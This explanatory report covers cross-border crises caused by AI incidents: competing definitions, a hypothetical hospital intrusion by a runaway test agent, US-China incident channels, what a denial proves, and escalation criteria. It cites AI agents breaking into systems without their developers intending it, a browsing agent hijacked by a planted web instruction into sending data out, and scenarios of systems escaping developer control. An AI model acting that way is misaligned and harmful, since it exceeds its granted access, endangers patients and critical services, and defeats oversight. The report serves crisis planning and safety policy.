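# Managing international crises caused by AI incidents: diplomacy, forensics, model logs and company cooperation

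## What an AI incident crisis is and what a response has to find out

An AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It becomes an AI incident crisis when it crosses a border and forces at least two governments to decide quickly what to do, before anyone has settled the facts. Most incidents stay inside one company or country, and only a few of those that cross a border become crises. Managing a crisis takes diplomacy, forensic investigation (the preservation and analysis of digital traces), and help from the companies that built, ran or hosted the system, because they hold most of the records.

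Managing international crises caused by AI became a practical problem in 2026. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes this as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish without its developer intending it to. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

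### Two definitions of an incident

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 and worked with a broad one of their own, which takes in near misses as well as harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, spent more than 18 months on its version. As the OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets it out, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

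- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the harm is only possible, the OECD speaks of an "AI hazard".

IAPS researchers Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh use a much narrower definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They count only discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property severely enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-onset problems.

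Each definition covers events that the other leaves out. A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects women for three years is an incident under the OECD definition but not under the IAPS one. If criminals steal a powerful model but have not yet used it, the OECD would class the theft as a hazard because no harm has occurred, while the IAPS definition could well cover it because danger is enough. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The OECD wants regulators in many countries to record and compare events, so its definition is broad, while IAPS wants to identify when one government should urgently alert another.

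Neither text mentions a border or a second government, so "AI incident crisis" needs its own definition. Whether an incident becomes a crisis also depends partly on how people describe it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that framing decides whether an incident is seen as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that needs an exceptional response. One country might leave an intrusion to a hospital's IT department, while another might bring the same intrusion to its cabinet.

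### Slow harms, outages and ordinary cyberattacks

Some AI harms are serious and international but never cause a crisis, because there is no particular moment when anyone has to decide what to do. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call these "standing conditions": continuing harms across a large population, with no clear start and no point of resolution. One of their examples is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If cross-border harm of this kind were enough to trigger an alert, the alert would stay on permanently. Gomez and colleagues propose instead that authorities track the rate of harm and act when it changes abnormally.

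Investigators of an AI crisis may have no clear place to start, whereas when a faulty software update crashes computers in several countries at once, the company that released it can look for the fault in that update. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI crises differ from traditional emergencies first of all in their speed. It adds that any plan for them must account for the difficulty of attribution, that is, of establishing which system, operator or state was behind the event. Chinese planners also seem to distinguish AI crises from ordinary software failures. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the authorities there are considering catastrophes worse than those software malfunctions ordinarily cause, and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security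 incidents separately from cyberattacks.

The line between an AI incident and a cyberattack is the hardest to draw, since one event can be both. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and harms whoever runs the system. An AI agent can break into a system without anyone intending an attack. That is a larger change than automation alone. The WannaCry ransomware already spread by itself, reaching more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries, including those of Britain's National Health Service, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) recounts, but it was built to do damage.

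There is some early evidence that this matters for preparedness. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated what governments could do in a range of hypothetical AI emergencies. Existing institutions could handle part of the response in the cyber scenarios, but much less of it in scenarios where developers lose control of a system. The study was a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative. The difference is still plausible, because governments have had decades of practice in responding to hackers.

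### The agent and the companies around it

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. It tries something, reads the result and decides what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits. An incident with an agent therefore has a history of reasoning steps, tool calls, reads from memory and actions on other systems, which Pustozerova and colleagues call a trajectory. Because agents pick up tools, data and helper agents as they work, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

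Several organisations can be involved in a single run. The *developer* trained the model. The *deployer* put it to use by writing its instructions and giving it tools and passwords. The *infrastructure provider* owns the computers, cloud service or network that the system ran on or passed through. Sometimes one company fills all these roles, but often the roles are split between companies, which can be in different countries. A logistics firm in one state can rent access to a model trained by a laboratory in a second, run the agent's software on a cloud machine in a third, and have the agent place orders on a website in a fourth. IAPS reports that Chinese developers already rent frontier-scale American computing power from cloud providers outside China.

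Each company also sees only its own part. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent calls a model that a vendor hosts. The vendor can see the model's input and output text and which customer account is paying, but not the agent's tools, the machine the agent runs on, or its effects on the outside world. The deployer controls the tools and the machine. If the deployer runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the model's developer may not know about the run.

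### A hospital at night

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company in country A has trained a new model and is testing how well an agent built on it can find weaknesses in computer networks. The company is both developer and deployer. The agent is supposed to stay inside a simulated network, on machines that the company rents from a cloud provider in country C, but a configuration mistake lets those machines reach the open internet. No one is watching the run. At 02:10 local time the agent logs in to the network of a hospital in country B with a password it found online and starts to map the servers. At 02:40 the patient-record system stops responding and the hospital begins to turn ambulances away.

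The hospital's technicians see log-ins from foreign addresses, a very fast series of commands, and a records system that has stopped working. They call the national cybersecurity agency, which calls the ministries. The addresses belong to the cloud provider in country C, and nothing points to country A, where nobody yet knows that anything has gone wrong. Officials in country B do not know whether this is an attack.

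The case is plausible. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as his example of what a US-China channel would be for. The same report mentions Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The hospital case is an incident under the OECD definition as soon as the records system fails, even though country B cannot yet tell that AI was involved. It is less clear whether the case meets the IAPS definition. Lives are in danger, but the need for a large-scale response depends on whether other hospitals will be hit, and nobody in country B knows that at 02:40.

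### Four questions

Country B has decisions to make before morning, and each depends on a fact it does not yet have. The technicians cannot protect other hospitals until they know how the intruder got in and what it did. The foreign ministry needs to know whom to call. The cabinet has to judge whether it is facing a hostile act, and somebody must decide when the ambulances can return. The following matches the questions in the hospital case to the people who can answer them.

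| Question | Decision that waits on it | Who holds the answer at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | How to repair the network and protect others | The hospital, for the effects; the company in A, for the agent's steps |
| Whose system was it? | Whom to contact | The cloud provider in C, for the customer's identity; the company in A, for the particular run |
| Was it intended? | Whether to treat it as a hostile act | The company in A, for the instructions it gave; if a state ordered it, that state's own services |
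| Has it stopped? | When to lift emergency measures | The company in A and the provider in C, for the run; the hospital, for its own network |

Several of these questions can be answered only with records from more than one organization. If the hospital sees no more commands after 03:00, the agent may have finished, or it may have moved on to another network. The company can confirm that it ended the run, but it cannot see whether the agent left a new user account on a hospital server, so answering the fourth question takes information from both. The first question is no easier, because putting events in order means combining records from machines whose clocks may show different times, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues list among the technical obstacles to reporting.

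The right-hand column lists no diplomats. Country A's ambassador can pass on only what the ministry at home has heard from the company, and the ministry hears only if the company notices the problem and chooses to report it. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives two scenarios that show how much this dependence matters. In one, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington, which operates the drone, tells Beijing that its behavior is unintended. In the other, a civilian laboratory in a third country has built a system that starts to accumulate resources and probe critical infrastructure, and China calls the United States about it. Neither government runs the system or has its records. The hospital case is much closer to the second scenario.

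Governments also can't count on companies to give them the facts in time. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary on the US-China channel. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) finds that expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

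Companies do not hold all the evidence either. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and only intelligence services and investigative journalists found them. If a state is behind an event, an agency may hold the decisive evidence of intent and refuse to share it, possibly even with its own country's diplomats.

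### Accident, misuse and attack

The most important political question is who, if anyone, intended the harm. In an accident, the people who deployed the system wanted no harm. In misuse by a private party, a person or group used the system to do harm without a state behind them. In a state attack, a government ordered or directed the harm. Researchers often use only two categories, as Chocron and colleagues do with unintentional and intentional harm. Governments need to divide the intentional cases further, because a criminal gang calls for police work and legal assistance, while a state attack raises the possibility of sanctions or retaliation. They cannot tell the two apart by the method used. WannaCry and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, both used ransomware, but investigators attributed the first to North Korea and the second to a criminal affiliate.

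AI agents have already filled all three roles, and each case involved commercial models. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Officials can therefore infer almost nothing about who was responsible or what they wanted from the involvement of a well-known American model alone.

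This is because the hospital sees only network traffic: a source address, a password and a string of commands. The agent's original instructions never cross the hospital's network. A careless company, an extortionist and an intelligence service can all rent a machine from the same provider in country C, use the same model and try the same leaked password. In each case, the hospital would record the same log-in at 02:10. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers pose the same difficulty, but agents act faster, and there is a realistic chance that nobody intended the intrusion.

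That chance makes any denial harder to judge. Country A would say "it was a test that went wrong" whether the incident was an accident or an attack. Before 2026, country B could have dismissed that claim as absurd. Now country B has to check it, and the records that could support it belong to a company in country A.

Traces found later can separate the cases. A ransom note, for instance, suggests criminals. Early in an incident, the absence of a note shows little, since spies do not leave them and some extortionists wait before sending one. Some cases are mixed. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that meets a planted instruction on a web page and starts to send data out. The agent's owner did not intend this, but whoever planted the instruction did, so investigators have to ask who intended the incident rather than whether it was intended.

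Chocron and colleagues think existing investigative methods are good enough for a single incident, but they worry about the number of incidents to come. Country B's problem is time, because each step of such an investigation involves another organisation with its own records and permissions. Whichever explanation proves right, it makes sense for country B to cut the hospital off from the network, copy its records before anyone repairs the servers, and ask the provider in country C to freeze the rented machines without wiping them. Mengesha and colleagues call such options "no-regret", and in their pilot the ones that ranked near the top under most strategies were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Retaliation makes sense under only one explanation, and country B cannot yet tell whether that explanation is right.

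## Warning channels between governments and what they cannot settle

In the hospital case, the foreign ministry of country B needs to know whom to call. Governments set up incident channels to settle that in advance. An incident channel is an agreed route, with named staff and procedures, by which one government warns another of an AI incident. People usually call it a hotline, which makes the telephone sound like the main part. A working channel has five parts:

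- a connection that works at any hour and does not depend on networks that the incident may have taken down
- staff at both ends who can follow a technical message and know whom to wake
- a message format, with fixed places for times, affected systems and how sure the sender is
- a trigger, meaning the agreed condition for using the channel
- a duty to answer, which fixes what the receiving government owes the sender and by when.

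A warning channel may be of little use if the person who answers lacks the authority to reply or the information the caller needs. Suppose country B has a secure line to country A, and an officer there answers at 03:00. If the officer cannot reply until a minister approves the text, and has no list of companies in country A that test agents on rented machines, country B learns nothing from the call.

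### From the 1963 hotline to the risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that diplomatic messages travelled too slowly in a nuclear crisis. Ruhl cites Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that his embassy gave its messages to a telegraph runner and could only pray that he would not dawdle. The hotline carried typed text, so translators had a fixed wording to work from. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but they still had to judge for themselves when to use it.

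Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. Ruhl proposes similar notices for AI, covering major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a government hears from its own officers when something goes wrong with a nuclear weapon, but may learn of an incident involving an AI agent from another government.

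In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres, staffed around the clock, have exchanged notices of missile launches and other treaty business in standard formats. Most of these messages are routine, but they give the officers who would handle an emergency daily practice with the equipment. Elmgren and Koh note that the American centre has a director from the State Department and a deputy who is a senior serving military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, so the office has both diplomatic and technical knowledge.

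Even a correct message may not reach the people who need it inside the government that receives it. On 25 January 1995, Russian early-warning crews took a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible submarine missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before the officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. In the hospital case, the technicians and the national cybersecurity agency are in the same position as the radar crews, and a warning that stops at country B's foreign ministry would not help them.

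### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines, a 1998 hotline between the capitals and the 2008 Defense Telephone Link between the militaries. Their record is poor. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, so if the hospital were American and the suspect Chinese, a call requested at 02:40 on Monday could not take place until 02:40 on Wednesday.

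Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recounts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried the defence line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. He warns that a hotline for AI could go unused in the same way. The equipment worked, but Beijing appears to withhold contact to show displeasure, as it did in 2022 when it suspended several military, law enforcement and climate talks over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

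At least one call reportedly succeeded. In the weeks before the 2020 US election, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence line to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl, who recounts the episode, cautions that most crisis communications are classified, so the public record may well overstate the share of failures. The 2020 call differed from the unanswered ones because no aircraft had collided, nobody had died, and the Chinese side had little to lose by answering.

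The two militaries also hold regular talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Officers meet on a schedule, not in emergencies, to review how each side has kept to agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they also settled topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Such talks let people who may one day have to call each other get acquainted, and let both sides review incidents after tensions have eased, but they offer little protection against a break in political relations.

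### The US-China AI channel, May to November 2026

US and Chinese delegations held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and White House officials, without the backing of an institution that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

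The current effort began at the summit between Xi and President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government issued no matching statement at first, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. The two governments described the effort differently, and neither mentioned an incident channel.

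That idea became prominent on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two sides would also notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the next day that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". They still had to discuss the protocols, including what the leading dangers were, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

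Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. The two governments described the result in nearly the same words but used different terms for the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to open a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although the Chinese text kept "AI".

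The difference in names may not matter, because the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. But "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, and an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could take the word literally and argue that a badly configured agent in a hospital network did not qualify. China also put more weight on principle in its readout of the meeting, calling for joint efforts against "misuse and abuse" and insisting that AI stay under human control. Neither government said publicly what counts as an incident.

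In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected the talks in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

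The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November does not seem to have filled those gaps. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the channel. The only firm commitment it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, which concerns the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and noted that Washington had yet to publish its own account.

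A more hopeful report, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. However, its publisher, BigGo Finance, is a financial news aggregator, and the Chinese readout contains no such phrase. The report also quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

As of 20 November, the channel is publicly known only as an agreement in principle, with no published staff, format, trigger or duty to answer. Governments often work out such procedures in private, so work may be under way. Progress on trade has been more visible. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a joint Board of Trade, which the leaders set up after the May summit, held its first meeting on 13 November and that its agricultural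 working group is due to meet soon. The leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The IAPS designs

The most detailed public plans for such a channel come from IAPS. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary line between the United States and China for sharing factual, technical information about urgent AI incidents. It would impose no enforceable commitments, which should make it easier to accept and leave China less to bargain over. Civilian agencies would run it, because political shocks are more likely to disrupt military contacts. Staff would exchange routine messages in quiet times to keep the line working, and every notice would follow a shared template. A three-tier framework would govern when and how to use the channel. Elmgren and Koh prefer the term "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

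The warning channel would not cover attribution, intelligence exchange or wider disputes over AI governance. Incidents that are clearly adversarial and the work of a state would go through other mechanisms.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing forum, modelled on the maritime talks and built around a channel of this kind. The forum would develop shared definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set up the notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after incidents. Its subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives, and both military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. The plan would also adapt the existing defence lines for military AI in the physical world. It would require more than the channel alone and take longer to build, but reviews after incidents would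 let the two governments examine evidence that nobody had at the time.

The voluntary design drops the duty to answer, which is the part that failed in 1999, 2001 and 2023. Elmgren and Koh rely instead on both governments seeing roughly equal danger and so having their own reasons to answer. That may hold when criminals have a stolen model, but it is harder to count on when one of the two governments is a suspect.

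Leaving out attribution is also harder during an incident than on paper, because staff can't separate hostile state operations from accidents unless they already know which is which. In the hospital case, the rule allows country B to send the address of the log-ins and the time of the failure, and country A to reply that a company has reported a runaway test. The channel doesn't cover whether country B should believe that reply. The rule still has a good reason behind it, because both sides would probably stop sending notices if every one started an argument about blame and secret sources.

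Some Chinese scholars would accept an exchange of incident reports under certain conditions. According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports an exchange if it is mutual, but rejects any arrangement that brings China into frameworks that Washington alone has defined.

It is unclear how much of this former negotiators would think feasible. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from unofficial expert dialogues or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. The former officials gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The second group, who had not negotiated with Beijing, were more hopeful about nearly everything. The difference is notable, but it is weak evidence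 because the survey covered only thirteen people, found mostly through one diplomat's contacts.

### Who answers the call

In the hospital case, country B needs a person at the other end of the channel who understands agents, can get answers from a company and can speak for the government. No single agency in Washington or Beijing has all three abilities. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

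Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing advanced models. CAISI has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it knows whom to contact at each company. These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports. A Chinese official who received a technical note from CAISI could reasonably wonder how far the rest of the US government supported the agency.

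Other American agencies have more influence but are less suited to the job. The National Security Agency has AI expertise and influence, but it conducts offensive cyber operations, so Beijing would be unlikely to believe it if it said an intrusion was an accident. The Office of the National Cyber Director focuses on defending networks. Bessent has influence with the president but a small staff. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has run classified tests on Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

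On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or put the regulator in charge. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart, but Asia Society says it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that matter. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large models and keeps the register that serves as the main clearance for AI services. It also answers to a Party commission through which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, can see its work, so a warning could reach senior leaders quickly. China has no close equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

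Neither proposed pairing includes the intelligence services or the military, so a diplomat in Washington or Beijing could in good faith deny an operation that nobody had told them about.

CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion last year and allocated $10 million of that, about half of one per cent, to CAISI, according to a letter to House appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funds for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that even a "limited" version of the centre, with basic evaluations and baseline standards, needs $26 million a year. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise spending on CAISI from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal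 year. That would be just above IFP's minimum, which is mainly for testing and standards. It is not clear that anyone has budgeted for officers who can read a model's records overnight. Asia Society gives no budget figures for the Chinese agencies.

### What a denial is worth

Even if all of this works and country A's officer says within the hour that the hospital intrusion is a test gone wrong, the other government may not be convinced. The researcher Christopher LaRoche discussed this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", The Straits Times reports. But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

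In 2015, the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel considers the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

A calculation shows how little a denial can do. The figures are invented for the purpose. Suppose officials in country B think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate and a 70% chance that it is an accident. They expect a denial in 95% of attacks, because attackers lie, and in 99% of accidents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of an attack after a denial:

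(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.285 ÷ 0.978 ≈ 29%

The denial has moved them by one percentage point. Now suppose that country A also sends records of the agent's run, and that these withstand inspection by outsiders. Officials in country B think that country A could produce such records in 70% of accidents, since companies sometimes keep poor logs, but in only 10% of attacks, since a convincing fake is hard to make:

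(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.03 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6%

The same assumptions also show what it means when no message arrives. The table applies them to 1,000 intrusions, of which 300 are attacks and 700 are accidents.

| What country B receives | Attacks | Accidents | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 285 | 693 | 29% |
| No denial | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Records that withstand inspection | 30 | 490 | 6% |
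| No such records | 270 | 210 | 56% |

A message is evidence of an accident only to the extent that governments send it more often after an accident than after an attack. Nearly every government would send a denial in either case, so a denial is almost no evidence. Records are much stronger evidence, but only as long as they are hard to fake. If an attacker could produce passable records in 60% of cases, receiving them would lower the probability of an attack only to about 27%, barely lower than after a denial alone.

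The 68% in the second row holds only if an innocent government almost always answers. Beijing left calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001 when it was the aggrieved party, so silence from Beijing may mean anger or a slow chain of approval. If a government ignores half of all calls whether or not it is guilty, its silence leaves the estimate at 30%. The figure for missing records applies only after country A has had a fair chance to find them, so their absence an hour into the crisis means very little.

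### What a bare call can still do

The call can still be useful despite these limits. War on the Rocks treats the US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. They have no means of enforcement or verification, but a channel can succeed as a confidence-building measure without proving anything.

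The main benefit of a warning channel is time. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A call cannot settle that question in minutes, but it can give leaders a reason to wait. If country A promises records by 08:00, country B can hold off until then, and a missed deadline would give country B some information too.

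Technicians could clear up some errors by talking, without any proof. For example, officials may have misread a time zone or confused the provider in country C with its customer in country A. A caller can also ask for action. If country B reads out the addresses and country A gets the company to stop the run, the hospital will see the commands stop. That would not show that the run was innocent, because an attacker can stop too, but it might protect another hospital. In some incidents, neither party to the call is a suspect. In Ruhl's example of a runaway system from a laboratory in a third country, Washington and Beijing would have little reason to doubt each other about whose system it was, and a plain warning would give them most of what they needed.

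The timing of a message can also make it more believable. An attacker loses nothing by denying involvement after the records system has failed, but a warning sent before country B has noticed anything gives the hospital a chance to shut the intruder out. Suppose that attackers would send such a warning in 2% of cases and that governments would send one in 20% of accidents. If the chance of an attack again starts at 30%, the warning would lower it to about 4%, which is lower than the inspected records would bring it. To send the warning in time, country A has to hear from the company while the agent is still mapping the servers, and then decide that a failed test is serious enough to report abroad.

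## Which incidents another government should be told about

When the company in country A discovers that its test agent has broken into a foreign hospital, someone has to decide whether to tell country B. Governments can settle this in advance by agreeing on an escalation threshold, the condition above which officials must report an incident to a higher authority or another government. If the threshold is low, officers receive so many notices about harmless events that they stop reading them closely. A low threshold also exposes near misses, which governments and companies would rather keep private because each one shows a rival where a laboratory's controls failed. A high threshold avoids both problems, but country B gets the warning only after the hospital has started turning ambulances away.

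Older warning systems handle this trade-off in different ways. A 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl accident, requires governments to report any nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border, however small the damage at home. Under the World Health Organization's rules, national officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. Countries must report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on these and other systems to set out eight criteria for AI.

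### The eight criteria

The team first reviewed how authorities in health, finance, aviation, nuclear safety and cybersecurity classify incidents, along with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They then arranged their criteria as a flowchart with three outcomes. Under *escalate*, governments mobilise a joint response; under *alert*, they share information or offer technical help; and under *discard*, they take no international action. The cut-off values are separate from the criteria, so governments with different tolerances for risk can adjust them without changing the procedure.

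Officials use criteria 1 and 2 to screen out incidents. Under criterion 1, they ask whether an AI system helped to cause the incident and record their confidence as high, medium or low. They drop the incident only if they are reasonably sure that AI played no part. If they are unsure, they keep it and continue looking for evidence. Under criterion 2, they check whether the system belongs to an excluded field, such as defence.

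Criterion 3 lists three events that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has stolen the weights (the parameters that make up a model) of a model with dangerous capabilities, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained
- the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down.

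Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for these triggers: there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer can notice that its model weights have been stolen but cannot see what the thief does with them.

Under criterion 4, officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause, and if they find any, they add up the harm and assess the cluster as one incident. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component such as a model or dataset, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same harmful behaviour in different models. A single company can reliably check only for shared components, because the other comparisons need reports from many companies.

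Under criterion 5, officials decide whether the harm falls into one of ten categories, including physical injury, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, and then rate it on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. They escalate the incident if they rate the harm as level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) in any category.

If the harm is less serious, officials consider its spread under criterion 6. They escalate if they have confirmed harm in two or more countries. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across a border and either containment requires action abroad or the damage is irreversible. If harm is spreading across a border but neither condition applies, they send an alert.

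Criterion 7 covers incidents that have stopped spreading but left permanent damage that affects other countries. For example, a financial dataset corrupted beyond repair in one country could disrupt markets elsewhere that depend on it. Officials start from the worst estimate that fits the evidence and revise it as they learn more. Criterion 8 provides for an alert after a near miss if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

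### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of them. The table gives each outcome and the main reason for it.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
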